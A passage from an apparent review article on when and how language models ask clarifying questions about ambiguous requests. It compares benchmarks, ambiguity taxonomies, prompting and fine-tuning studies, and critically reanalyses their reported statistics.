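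Su and Cardie also compared the types of ambiguity that models and people found. When a model recognised that a question was ambiguous, GPT-5 assigned one or more types based on the model's explanation. Models attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did and, to a lesser extent, to different versions of the same work. They mentioned scope far less often. An assistant with this bias would tend to ask "Which one do you mean?" when a person would ask "How much detail do you want?" The people weren't necessarily right, though. Under the logical-conflict test of Lee and colleagues, the question about fighting in the First World War would be clear, because "Europe" and "the Western Front" are compatible answers.

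### Place, time and taste in longer conversations

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,020 ambiguous queries, 85 for each of 12 types. Language models wrote about 95% of the queries. As in CLAMBER, the prompt tells a model to answer if the request is clear and to ask if it isn't. The table shows how often models responded to the first message with a clarifying question for seven of the types.

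| Type | Example | Average of ten models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help me write a report. | 96% | 73% to 100% |
| Shared knowledge | You remember the new update, right? | 95% | 69% to 100% |
| Value | Recommend a good movie. | 83% | 59% to 99% |
| Temporal | When does the meeting start? | 81% | 73% to 100% |
| Spatial | Tell me how to reach London. | 64% | 60% to 76% |
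| Entity | Who is the real Spider-Man? | 60% | 4% to 78% |
| Scope | Tell me about quantum computing. | 54% | 16% to 86% |

All ten models asked about temporal gaps more often than spatial ones, which fits CLAMBER's result for ChatGPT. Nine of the ten scored between 60% and 70% on spatial gaps, a much narrower range than for scope or entity gaps. Perhaps about a third of the spatial queries look answerable without a location. A model can usefully answer a question about reaching London by listing airports and railway stations, but it can't give the start time of an unnamed meeting.

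The "value" type is closest to CLAMBER's personal category, since what makes a film good depends on the viewer. Models asked about it fairly often. But every first message in the benchmark is ambiguous, so a model that always asked would score 100%. The figures show which gaps prompt a question, but they don't measure whether models can tell ambiguous requests from complete ones.

Luo and colleagues then continued each conversation with six kinds of simulated user. One answered precisely, one refused to say more, and the others were vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. Every model's accuracy fell after the first turn, and the researchers interpret this drop as a tendency to answer too soon as conversations get longer.

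Much of that fall seems to come from the scoring. OpenAI's o3 scored 71.8% on the first turn and averaged 64.2% across the six kinds of user. Multiplying the two gives 46.1%, exactly its reported score for the second turn, and the same calculation is accurate to within a point for the other nine models. A model apparently has to get both turns right to score on the second, so its score was almost certain to fall. The third turn leaves out the precise and refusing users, the two kinds the model should answer. On that turn, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asks a lot, rose from 64% to 80%, while Qwen 2.5 7B, which tends to answer, fell from 51% to 21%.

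The results for individual kinds of user also show no general reluctance to ask. After a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of the time and otherwise asked another question. When the user declined to clarify, for example by saying "Just make the plan for me", Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in only 14.5% of cases. Such a user has good reason to be annoyed by a second question. Qwen 2.5 7B did well with both kinds of user, but it also answered after most vague replies, when it should have asked again. Each of these models appears to favor either asking or answering, without adjusting much to what the user has just said.

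*ClarEval* (2026) found something similar among programming agents. The number of turns an agent needed to clarify a request hardly varied with the type of ambiguity but varied a lot between models. Across the types, GPT5-Coder needed 1.4 to 1.6 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.3 to 2.5, mainly because GPT5-Coder often asked several questions in one turn.

Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the models' questions by how closely each one matched a single reference question. Questions about concrete gaps, such as a missing entity, scored higher than questions about a person's underlying intentions or preferences. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that models ask worse questions in the personal category, because there are many sensible ways to ask about someone's taste in films, and most of them won't match the reference.

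### What people ask about when they build together

None of these tests shows what a person would have asked. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, sees the target structure and types instructions to the builder, who places the blocks. They gave models the same conversations up to the points where people had asked a question or where an expression was ambiguous, and compared the models' responses with the people's.

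The human builders mostly asked about the task. If the architect left out a colour or a direction, the builder typed "what color blocks ?" or "how should they be oriented". In CLAMBER's terms, a missing colour is a task-specific gap and a missing direction could be a spatial one. Builders also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which none of the models did.

The researchers focused on 16 expressions that could refer to more than one thing in the game, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. The human builders didn't ask the speaker to clarify any of them. The models asked about between zero and five, with Llama 3.3 70B asking about the most.

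Guessing usually worked for people because a misplaced block is easy to move. But when one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder guessed and had to redo much of it. A model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the structure, a question that might have spared the builder the rework.

The contrast between people and models is weaker than it first appears, because the models were told to include a question if anything was potentially unclear and the human players were not. The models were also mostly small, and one person judged whether their questions were relevant. Where people had asked about colour or orientation, models often asked much the same question in more words. The study is stronger evidence that people tolerate ambiguous references than that models overlook gaps in the task.

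### Asking when a question has a price

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) set up a stricter building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, removing exactly one detail at a time. Each session has 20 instructions from each of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Twelve of each speaker's instructions leave out either a colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess is that the new blocks match the ones just placed, which is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only 4 of Lisa's.

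A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. The builder may ask one question per instruction. If a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.75. A builder who had learned how the speakers differ would ask about all twelve of Lisa's instructions and none of Pia's.

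| Model | Average questions to Pia | Average questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

No model came close to that strategy. GPT-5.1 hardly asked at all, while Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. In a separate experiment without questions, GPT-5.1 had lowered its confidence noticeably when following Lisa's incomplete instructions, so it could detect her unreliability but didn't act on it when it could ask. People did adjust in an earlier version of the game, where those who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody replied.

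The models were, by contrast, very good at choosing what to ask about. All but four of their 168 questions were about the missing colour or number, and the other four were about positions in structures that were hard to build. Almost all the questions came from Gemini (95) and Claude (72), so this result can't show how well GPT-5.1 chooses its questions.

### One missing detail or several

A model that has to build a tower must write down a colour and a position for every block. If the instruction gives no colour, the model finds the gap when it tries to fill one in. Like a form in GUS, the game has a short list of details, one of which is blank. But a list of gift ideas doesn't have to state the mother's hobbies, so a model can write the whole list without noticing that it has assumed some. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* describes this as silently assigning values to things the model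 never asked about.

Scoring is also simpler when an instruction has only one gap. In the block game, any question about the missing colour is right. The gift request has four gaps, so a model that chose one at random and was scored against a single reference question would fail to match it three times out of four. This may explain part of ChatGPT's high rate of "wrong aspect" errors.

There is still evidence that models target their questions poorly when the scoring allows for several gaps. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 518 queries based on real Baidu searches and blurred details such as the time, region or criteria. A model could ask one, two or three questions before a research agent ran the search. A simulated user answered from the original query, or replied "unknown" if the query didn't contain the answer. In one example, "best universities for AI in Europe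 for master's study" becomes "best universities for AI". A question about the region recovers "Europe", but the search still won't cover master's degrees unless the model asks about them too.

Many of the models defaulted to asking about the region, and often got "unknown" in reply. The question is easy to think of because almost any search could concern a particular place. Any short list of categories, including CLAMBER's, carries this risk, because a model can always ask "where?" even when the answer wouldn't change anything. The benchmark is a little harsh on such questions, since a real person would usually know which country they meant even if they hadn't typed it.

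Even so, every model's questions improved the search results, and a second and third question generally improved them further. Among the models, GPT-5.2 did best when each could ask only one question, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo overtook it with three. Choosing the most useful first question seems to be a different skill from covering several gaps in a few questions.

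## Whether giving a model the categories improves its questions

The easiest way to use a classification is to put it in a model's prompt. If an experiment changes only the prompt, any difference in the model's questions comes from the prompt and not from training. In these experiments, questions improved little when the prompt only defined the categories. They improved somewhat more when the model had to apply the categories before writing a question, or when the prompt included worked examples.

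### Types that tell the model what to do

*Clarifying Ambiguities* sorts queries by what a clarifying question should do to them. It finds earlier schemes unsuitable for prompts because some of their types overlap or lack clear definitions, and most call for either working out what the query means or narrowing it down. The paper makes each of these actions a type and adds a third, broadening the query, because studies of search logs show that people do this too.

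- *Semantic*: a word or name in the query could mean several things, so the question should find out which one the person means.
- *Specify*: the focus is clear but covers too much, so the question should narrow it.
- *Generalize*: the query is about something specific, but a broader one might be closer to what the person wants.

Most of CLAMBER's examples of missing information would fall under *specify*. The requests for gifts and for a route to New York would both get this label, which indicates that the request needs narrowing but not whether the model should ask about a person or a place. *Generalize* applies when someone has asked for something narrower than they need, rather than left out a detail, so it has no counterpart in CLAMBER.

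The team's main example is the search query "mirror effect in small room". The model first writes an analysis that the user doesn't see. It chooses *specify*, because the person might want a definition of the effect or advice about the shape or position of mirrors. It also chooses *generalize*, because the person's real interest might be interior design. It then writes five questions. Three narrow the query to the science of how mirrors affect our perception of space, where to place mirrors to brighten the room, and the role of their shape. The other two broaden it to tips on designing small rooms and making the most of the space.

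CLAMBER's scheme would probably label this query "what", which suggests none of the five questions.

### Reading the definitions and using them

The team compared four prompts, each with a few worked examples. They used one small model, a compressed version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, Qulac and ClariQ, contain mostly short web queries, each with about 13 clarifying questions written by people. RaoCQ contains posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, each with four or five reference questions.

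The scores use BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The model wrote several questions for each query, and the team compared each one with every reference question and kept the highest score.

| Prompt | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: write a question | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| Definitions only: read the three definitions, then write a question | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
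| Free reasoning: explain why the query is ambiguous, then write a question | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Type prediction: read the definitions, explain which types apply, then write a question | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

The design separates the effect of reading the definitions from the effect of using them. When the model asked its question without reasoning first, the definitions lowered its score by 0.1 to 0.9 points. When it reasoned first, adding the definitions and asking it to predict a type raised its score by 1.4 to 2.0 points, and this increase was statistically significant on all three datasets.

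The most ambiguous queries in ClariQ were a partial exception. On these, the definitions alone scored 79.7, above the standard prompt (78.5) and free reasoning (78.0) but well below type prediction (82.4).

It is less clear that the improvement comes from these three types in particular. The gain over free reasoning was about the same whether the model predicted *semantic* or *specify* (1.8 and 2.0 points on ClariQ, 2.0 and 1.9 on RaoCQ). The team didn't compare the predicted types with human labels or try a different set of types. Any short checklist that makes a model consider more than one direction might work just as well. The scoring would favour such a checklist, since a more varied set of questions is more likely to include one that resembles a reference.

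There is some evidence that the model's predictions weren't random. The model chose *generalize* for under 2% of the cases in Qulac and ClariQ but for 12% in RaoCQ, where people describe their problems at length and may be asking about the wrong detail.

### From questions to search results

The team also tested whether the questions led to better searches. A simulated user received a full description of what the person wanted and answered one question per turn for three turns. A model then condensed the conversation into a new query for a search engine. The table shows the results after the first question, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

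| Search collection | No question | Standard | Definitions only | Free reasoning | Type prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Web 2009–2012 | 0.123 | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| TREC Web 2013–2014 | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| TREC DL Hard | 0.084 | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

Most of the improvement came from asking a question at all. The standard prompt achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from type prediction. On the first turn, type prediction beat free reasoning by at most 0.006, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

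More questions did not always help. With type prediction, the score on the 2009–2012 collection fell from 0.244 after one question to 0.233 after two and 0.213 after three, while on DL Hard it rose from 0.125 to 0.184 and then 0.188. The team attributes the drop to the web queries not being very ambiguous. If so, the second and third questions were unnecessary, but the model could not skip them because the experiment required three turns.

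In another version of the test, the model offered five rewritten queries and the simulated user picked one, which helped less than asking a question. On DL Hard, every prompt did worse than leaving the original query alone.

The team reports a correlation of 0.92 between the similarity scores and the search results, with a p-value of 0.08. A correlation of 0.92 across four data points gives exactly that p-value, so the calculation probably used one average for each prompt. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a question closer to a reference leads to a better search for any particular query.

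### Different schemes in the same prompt

Lee and colleagues compared schemes by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the list of categories. They used CLAMBER's scheme, the Paris types, a scheme based on linguistic defects, and their own four classes based on logical conflict. The model had to assign a category and then either answer the query or ask a clarifying question. The prompt included a relevant Wikipedia passage when the researchers had one.

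The first two columns of scores show how well each model separated ambiguous queries from unambiguous ones. The last column shows how closely each model's questions resembled reference questions, measured with BERTScore.

| Model | Scheme in the prompt | F1, ambiguous | F1, unambiguous | Question similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | CLAMBER | 69.58 | 36.70 | 81.34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Paris types | 65.82 | 17.06 | 86.18 |
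| Qwen2.5 14B | Linguistic defects | 67.86 | 28.42 | 83.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Logical conflict | 75.25 | 64.84 | 86.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | CLAMBER | 36.20 | 28.57 | 82.08 |
| Llama 2 7B | Paris types | 64.99 | 0.00 | 84.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | Linguistic defects | 64.92 | 0.00 | 82.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | Logical conflict | 69.83 | 64.21 | 83.69 |

A model that called every query ambiguous would score an F1 of about 65 on the ambiguous queries and 0 on the others, which is what Llama 2 scored with the Paris types. Qwen's 69.58 with CLAMBER's scheme is only about 5 points higher than that 65. If every response contained a valid label, the F1 scores imply that Qwen flagged about 98% of the ambiguous queries and 77% of the unambiguous ones with CLAMBER's scheme, and about 92% and 48% with the logical-conflict classes. The second result is clearly better, but an assistant that followed those labels would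 still ask a needless question about nearly half of the unambiguous queries.

The test favoured the logical-conflict scheme because Lee and colleagues used the same criterion to label the queries. Requests for advice or ideas, like the one for gifts, count as unambiguous in their data, so a model that applied CLAMBER's personal category correctly would lose points. But this can't explain the whole result. These open-ended requests make up about 41% of the unambiguous queries. Even if Qwen flagged all of them as ambiguous, it must also have flagged about three-fifths of the closed questions, which include "Who directed The Godfather?" Most of those would be clear under CLAMBER's definitions too.

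The choice of queries is a more serious problem for anyone interested in the personal and temporal categories. Lee and colleagues had left out questions whose answers depend on the user or change over time, so those categories had little chance to help in the comparison.

The wording of the prompt may also have put CLAMBER at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues rewrote its personal category as a query "underspecified with respect to a person, entity, or agent needed to answer it". That fits a query with an unidentified "he" better than one that leaves out a mother's tastes. CLAMBER's version listed eight ways for a query to be ambiguous and gave one short description of a clear query. The logical-conflict version had two classes of ambiguous query and two of clear query, and it stated that requests for advice, examples or lists need no clarification. Some of its advantage may come from that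 instruction rather than from the idea of logical conflict.

### Categories from linguistics

In the master's thesis *Who won the last elections?* (University of Amsterdam), Huang (2025) tested whether categories help a model recognise underspecified questions. The thesis draws on linguistic theory and sorts gaps by how the wording leaves something open.

| Category | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
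| Missing necessary components | Ok Google, what's the capital? | Which country or region |
| Undetermined lexicons or references | When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs? | The football team or the baseball team |
| Undetermined perspective or granularity | When was the First World War broke out? | The political trigger or the first military action |
| Undetermined standard or preference | Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023. | What "best" means to this person |

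In CLAMBER's terms, the first example has a spatial gap, and the last probably has a personal one. A question can belong to more than one category. Huang does not see this overlap as a problem, because the categories are meant to teach a model what underspecification is, and nobody scores the model on choosing the right one.

The main test used 855 queries, about half of them underspecified, from three existing datasets, including CLAMBER. Huang first asked twelve models to classify the queries without explaining what "underspecified" meant. None got more than 71% right, and a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters did as well as DeepSeek models with 671 billion. Huang then gave the small Qwen model different amounts of help.

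| Help in the prompt | Plain prompt | Structured prompt, "request" | Structured prompt, "query" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| Category names | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Category names and definitions | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| 150 examples with verdicts only | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| Category names and 150 examples with categories and reasoning | 70% | 73% | 71% |
| The same names and examples, plus definitions | 68% | 73% | 73% |

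A program generated the structured prompts, which differed mainly in whether they called the input a "request" or a "query". That small change moved accuracy by up to two points, which is also how much the best result improved on the plain prompt with no help.

The thesis describes the improvement from the categories as significant, but whether it is significant depends on the comparison. Against structured prompts without categories, five of six tests of the three best versions gave p-values below 0.05. Against the plain prompt, the p-values were all between 0.07 and 0.10. Huang also selected those three versions from twelve because they scored highest, which makes a chance result more likely.

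The examples with only verdicts were a useful control because they showed that examples alone did not raise accuracy. But the fuller examples contained written reasoning as well as categories, so the extra accuracy may have come from seeing that reasoning, regardless of what the categories were called.

### How common underspecified questions are

Huang used the best version of the classifier to sort 1,000 questions from each of three standard collections. It labelled 30.0% of the questions underspecified in Natural Questions (real Google searches), 39.4% in HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and 9.8% in TriviaQA (quiz questions).

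*Who is the richest club in the championship?*, the version of this work published in July 2026, leaves the categories out of the classifier's prompt and uses them only to check and annotate a small set of queries by hand. The computation required may be one reason, since the longest plain prompt in the thesis averaged about 18,700 tokens and took around 12 hours to run on the test set. The simpler classifier correctly labelled about 71% of the main test queries and 77% of the 150 that an expert had checked. The share of questions it labelled underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA to 53.4% in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions.

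These percentages are rough. The thesis's F1 scores imply that its classifier wrongly flagged about three in ten of the fully specified queries in its test. If it did so at the same rate on Natural Questions, false alarms could account for most of the 30%. The rate must have been lower on TriviaQA, where it flagged under 10% of the questions. The ordering is more believable than the exact shares, since people who write quiz questions try to leave only one possible answer.

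Missing details can make a reasonable answer look wrong. The question "who sang the american anthem at the super bowl" doesn't give a year. The official answer is Pink, but GPT-4o named Chris Stapleton, who sang it in 2023. To measure the effect, *Who is the richest club in the championship?* had one model add the missing context to each flagged question and another answer it. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score for matching the official answers rose from 37.0 to 57.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 38.8 to 50.0, and on TriviaQA its score fell slightly.

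The researchers treat these gains as an upper limit because the rewriting model could see the official answer. A person replying to a clarifying question would usually know which Super Bowl they meant, but not who sang at it.

### Where the results agree and clash

All three lines of work suggest that a list of definitions does little by itself. The definitions lowered question similarity slightly in the Paris experiments and never raised accuracy in Huang's. Lee and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested other prompts on the same queries. One prompt had no categories and only told Qwen that "The question is ambiguous" was an acceptable reply. With this prompt, Qwen scored 78.57 on ambiguous queries and 78.17 on unambiguous ones, better than with any of the four schemes in the main comparison. This isn't a strict test, because the prompts asked for different kinds of response,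 but it still counts against the definitions.

Qwen did much better, scoring 86.72 and 88.16, when it reasoned step by step about the logical-conflict classes and was given one example of each. But on factual questions without a Wikipedia passage, this prompt scored about the same as the one without categories (45.27 and 69.87, against 45.32 and 69.18). Reasoning about categories can't supply a missing fact, such as that two people share a name.

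The Paris types helped a model write questions in the Paris experiments, but in Lee and colleagues' comparison they made models call nearly everything ambiguous. These results can both be right, because the Paris prompts always asked for a clarifying question and never let the model answer instead. The types may help a model choose what to ask without helping it decide whether to ask. With Llama 2, they even did slightly better than the logical-conflict classes on question similarity.

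Huang's disagreement with Lee and colleagues is deeper, because it concerns which requests count as underspecified. When the prompt included the categories and examples, Huang's model switched to labelling "Find a recipe for gluten-free brownies" underspecified, because the person hadn't said whether the brownies should be fudgy or cakey. This matched the dataset's label and counted as an improvement. Under Lee and colleagues' criterion of logical conflict, the request would be clear, since two good recipes don't contradict each other. The same change would therefore raise a model's score in Huang's study and lower it in Lee and colleagues' study.

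Better detection also may not lead to more questions. Su and Cardie found that models seldom asked about ambiguity they could recognise, even counting responses that asked a clarifying question but also gave an answer.

None of this shows that the labels "who", "where", "when" and "what" improve a model's questions. Only Lee and colleagues put these labels in a prompt, and they changed the wording and included CLAMBER's other categories. With that prompt, Qwen's questions were the least similar to the references.

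### What similarity to a reference question misses

Similarity scores are a weak guide to whether a question is useful. CLAMBER's reference question for the gift request is "What specific preferences does your mother have?" The question "What specific qualifications does your mother have?" has almost the same wording but would rarely help anyone choose a present. A question about the budget would be useful, but its wording is different, so it would probably score lower.

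In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the similarity scores also depend on reference questions that a language model wrote after seeing the intended reading of each query. For "What does Billy Preston play?", the reference question is whether the person means the singer-songwriter or the basketball player, and a model scores well by naming the same two people in a similar sentence. The Paris definition of *semantic* mentions names that could refer to several entities, which may be why those types did so well. The scores also cover only one class of ambiguous query, with roughly 74 examples in the test set, nearly all of them factual questions, so they show very little about how to ask someone about their tastes or circumstances.

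Keeping only the best match, as the Paris team did, also ignores the effort of reading the model's other questions. Suppose the person who typed "mirror effect in small room" wants to know where to hang a mirror to brighten the room. If the model's question about the shape of mirrors closely matches a reference, the model gets a high score even if its other questions are poor. The person would still have to read all five to find one that helps.

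## Training on examples built around missing details

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on many incomplete requests, each paired with the question the model should ask. A prompt can also describe missing information, but the model then has to apply that description anew to each request. Small models fine-tuned this way ask for missing details much more often. Whether they also ask fewer needless questions depends largely on the complete requests in their training data.

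### Building the examples

The simplest version of the recipe starts with a complete request and works backwards:

1. Take a request that includes everything needed for a good response.
2. Delete one detail.
3. Record the detail and, if the dataset has a classification, its kind.
4. Write the question that would recover it.
5. Add complete requests, with a direct answer as the target response.
6. Fine-tune the model on both sorts of example.

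With CLAMBER's categories, the recipe might produce these examples:

| Category | Complete request | Request with the detail deleted | Target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Suggest some gifts for my mother, who loves gardening. | Suggest some gifts for my mother. | What does your mother enjoy? |
| Spatial | Tell me how to reach New York from Boston. | Tell me how to reach New York. | Where are you starting from? |
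| Temporal | How many goals did Argentina score in the 2022 men's World Cup? | How many goals did Argentina score in the men's World Cup? | Which year do you mean? |
| Task-specific | Show me how to convert a string to an integer in Python. | Show me how to convert a string to an integer. | Which programming language are you using? |

Whoever deletes the detail knows exactly what is missing, so nobody has to guess what a stranger meant.

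Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make the target response more probable. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target response, training tries to reduce this sum:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The target for the Argentina request begins with "Which" when the year is missing, so training makes that opening more likely. When the year is included, the target begins with an answer. The requests are otherwise identical, so the model can learn which opening to use only from whether the year is present.

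Deleting a detail from a request doesn't guarantee that the original request was complete. "Suggest some gifts for my mother, who loves gardening" doesn't include a budget. If it is used as a complete example, it trains the model to answer without asking about money. But if the dataset also contains a version with a budget, and somebody deletes that budget, the identical request becomes an incomplete example whose target response is a question about money.

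Some teams create the two kinds of request separately instead of deleting details from complete requests. *Zero-Shot and Efficient Clarification Need Prediction in Conversational Search* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write a set of ambiguous queries and a set of specific ones. This takes little work, but the sets may differ in style as well as completeness.

None of the training sets described below uses "who", "where", "when" and "what". They record other things about the gap:

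- Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, describe each missing detail in free text and score its importance.
- ClariLM, a 2025 system, organises its examples by facet, meaning an aspect of the request that the person has left open.
- *ClarifyCoder* (2025) uses programming problems that are ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent.
- ClariEdge, the dataset released with *A Small Model Asks Better*, records which expression is unclear and what it could refer to.

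Requests to software tools can leave out another kind of detail, the inputs a tool needs to run. In *AskToAct*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues train models to ask for whatever is missing from these requests. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on CLAMBER's labels, but it only predicts a label and doesn't write questions.

### Importance scores and answer options

Qian and colleagues called their dataset IN3, short for Intention-in-Interaction. Its training set has 1,012 vague tasks and 249 clear ones, on subjects from cooking to programming. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, starting from examples written by people, and suggested what each one lacked. Human annotators then revised the suggestions.

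A vague task in IN3 lacks 3.6 details on average. Each detail has an importance score from 1 to 3, a question that would recover it, and usually about three possible answers. "I would like to plan a trip to Paris next month" lacks six:

| Missing detail | Importance | Nearest CLAMBER category |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stay | 3 | Temporal |
| Budget | 2 | Task-specific |
| Type of accommodation | 2 | Personal or task-specific |
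| Activities | 2 | Personal |
| Help with transport in Paris | 2 | Task-specific |
| Food preferences | 1 | Personal |

This design avoids two weaknesses of CLAMBER's labels by listing several gaps for one request and indicating which to ask about first. The list still omits where the person is travelling from, which CLAMBER's "where" category would have prompted an annotator to consider.

IN3 also applies the label "vague" broadly. It counts "Write a Python code to solve quadratic equations" as vague because the person hasn't said how the program should receive the coefficients, whether it should handle complex solutions, or which library to use. None of these details scores a 3, and most people would probably accept a program with sensible defaults. About 80% of the training tasks are labeled vague, so a model trained on them gets far more examples that call for asking than for going ahead.

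To turn the lists into training examples, Qian and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 talk to each other. One played the user, sometimes replying curtly and sometimes enthusiastically and at length. The other played the assistant and could see the annotations. It first wrote down whether the task was vague and what was missing. If the task was vague, it asked one question at a time, offering possible answers, and then summarized what the user wanted. If the task was clear, it went straight to the summary.

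The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these conversations to produce Mistral-Interact. Undergraduate-level volunteers then discussed 108 new tasks with it and three other models, so this is one of the few tests in which people answered the models' questions.

| Measure | Mistral 7B (prompted) | GPT-4 (prompted) | Mistral-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of vague or clear | 49% | 82% | 85% |
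| Details of importance 3 that it asked about | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| Details of importance 2 | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Details of importance 1 | 23% | 38% | 28% |
| Details asked about in each turn | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Details for which it offered possible answers | 42% | 40% | 84% |

The clearest change was in how the model asked questions. Mistral-Interact asked about roughly one detail per turn and usually suggested answers, as in its training conversations. It was also somewhat better than the prompted Mistral at finding important missing details, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the prompted model was a later version already trained to follow instructions.

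Mistral-Interact's 85% accuracy at judging vagueness is lower than the 88% a model would have scored by calling every task vague, since 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague. Qian and colleagues don't report how many of its 16 mistakes involved the 13 clear tasks, so it could have questioned all of those or none.

It also asked about 4.5 details per task, while the annotators had listed 3.7 per vague task. Judging by its success at each level of importance, it probably covered about 2.4 of the listed details, which would mean that nearly half of what it asked about was not on the list. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since the annotators could have missed details, but each one took up a volunteer's time.

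In a further test with ten vague tasks, an agent received either the original request or the summary Mistral-Interact wrote after asking its questions. With the summary, the share of unnecessary steps in the agent's plans fell from 22% to 2%. The extra details helped the agent, but the team didn't give it summaries from a prompted model, so it's unclear whether a model needs fine-tuning to obtain those details.

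### Asking more and asking at the right time

*CLAIM* describes ClariLM and provides a better test of IN3 as training data. Its researchers, two of whom had worked on ClariLM, rebuilt that system from its original description. ClariLM learned from about 120,000 synthetic examples through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on IN3 alone. They tested both models on ClariLM's own test set, IN3, and CLAMBER, which they used only for testing.

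ClariLM, the trained model, had higher overall accuracy than the untrained Llama in deciding whether to ask. On ClariLM's test set, it was correct in 81% of cases, compared with 61% for Llama. On CLAMBER, it scored 64% and Llama scored 55%.

*CLAIM* doesn't report needless questions separately, but its accuracy and F1 scores, together with the share of requests that need a question, are enough to estimate them. On IN3, the calculation gives whole numbers of tasks, which suggests the method is sound. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the share of incomplete requests that the model questioned, and the second is the share of complete requests that it questioned.

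| Model | ClariLM's test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67% / 47% | 87% / 85% | 56% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on IN3 | 75% / 27% | 93% / 31% | 57% / 45% |
| ClariLM | 89% / 32% | 98% / 69% | 75% / 46% |

Training on IN3 made the model better at telling clear tasks from vague ones in IN3's own test set. The untrained model asked questions about 11 of the 13 clear tasks, while the trained model asked about 4 and also caught more of the vague ones. With only 13 clear tasks, the size of the drop in needless questions is a rough estimate. The improvement partly carried over to ClariLM's test set, where the rate of needless questions fell from 47% to 27%.

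The benefit of training on IN3 did not carry over to CLAMBER, where the trained model was hardly better than the untrained one at deciding when to ask. ClariLM's gain on CLAMBER came entirely from asking about many more of the ambiguous queries, and it still asked about 46% of the clear ones.

One reason may be that the datasets differ on which requests need a clarifying question. IN3 labels a request for a simple program as vague, while many of CLAMBER's queries are factual questions that look complete unless the model knows that a name or title has several meanings.

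*ClarifyCoder* shows a different drawback of training a model to ask. It generated ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent versions of programming problems, then trained a model to ask about them before writing code. The reasoning was that human engineers ask about unclear requirements, while language models usually start coding right away.

| Version of the model | Asked a question | Solved the problem after clarification |
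|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.12% | 41.95% |
| After training | 57.42% | 35.3% |
| After training, with loss calculated only on the response | 63.61% | 29.38% |

The model asked questions more than twice as often but solved fewer problems, and the version that asked most often solved the fewest. If the added questions had recovered useful details and nothing else had changed, the success rate should have risen. Perhaps many of the questions were poor, or the training weakened the model's coding.

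*ClarifyCoder* does not report how often the model asks needless questions about clear problems, so the higher rate of asking could mean that the model learned to spot faulty requirements or only that it learned to ask questions about programming problems in general.

### Clear requests that look ambiguous

ClariEdge, from a team at IBM, directly addresses needless clarifying questions. It covers conversations in which a person's last message may need clarification because of what was said earlier or because of documents a search returned. For example, someone who has heard about two credit cards may ask "What are the rewards of this credit card?"

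The training set has 967 ambiguous queries and two kinds of clear query, called negatives. The 1,800 easy negatives are ordinary clear questions from existing conversations. The 742 hard negatives look ambiguous, but earlier parts of the conversation make them clear. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" seems to need a clarifying question, but the person has already said "I work in the Northeast division".

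The team built the hard negatives from a model's failed attempts to write ambiguous questions. The researchers asked Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, to add ambiguous questions to existing conversations, then read the results and found that many were clear. In one conversation about bots, the model had added "What are their capabilities?", where "their" could only mean the bots. Another failure was "Which one has the best battery life?", which asks for a comparison of everything already mentioned. The researchers kept the clear questions as hard negatives and moved the ambiguous ones to the ambiguous group.

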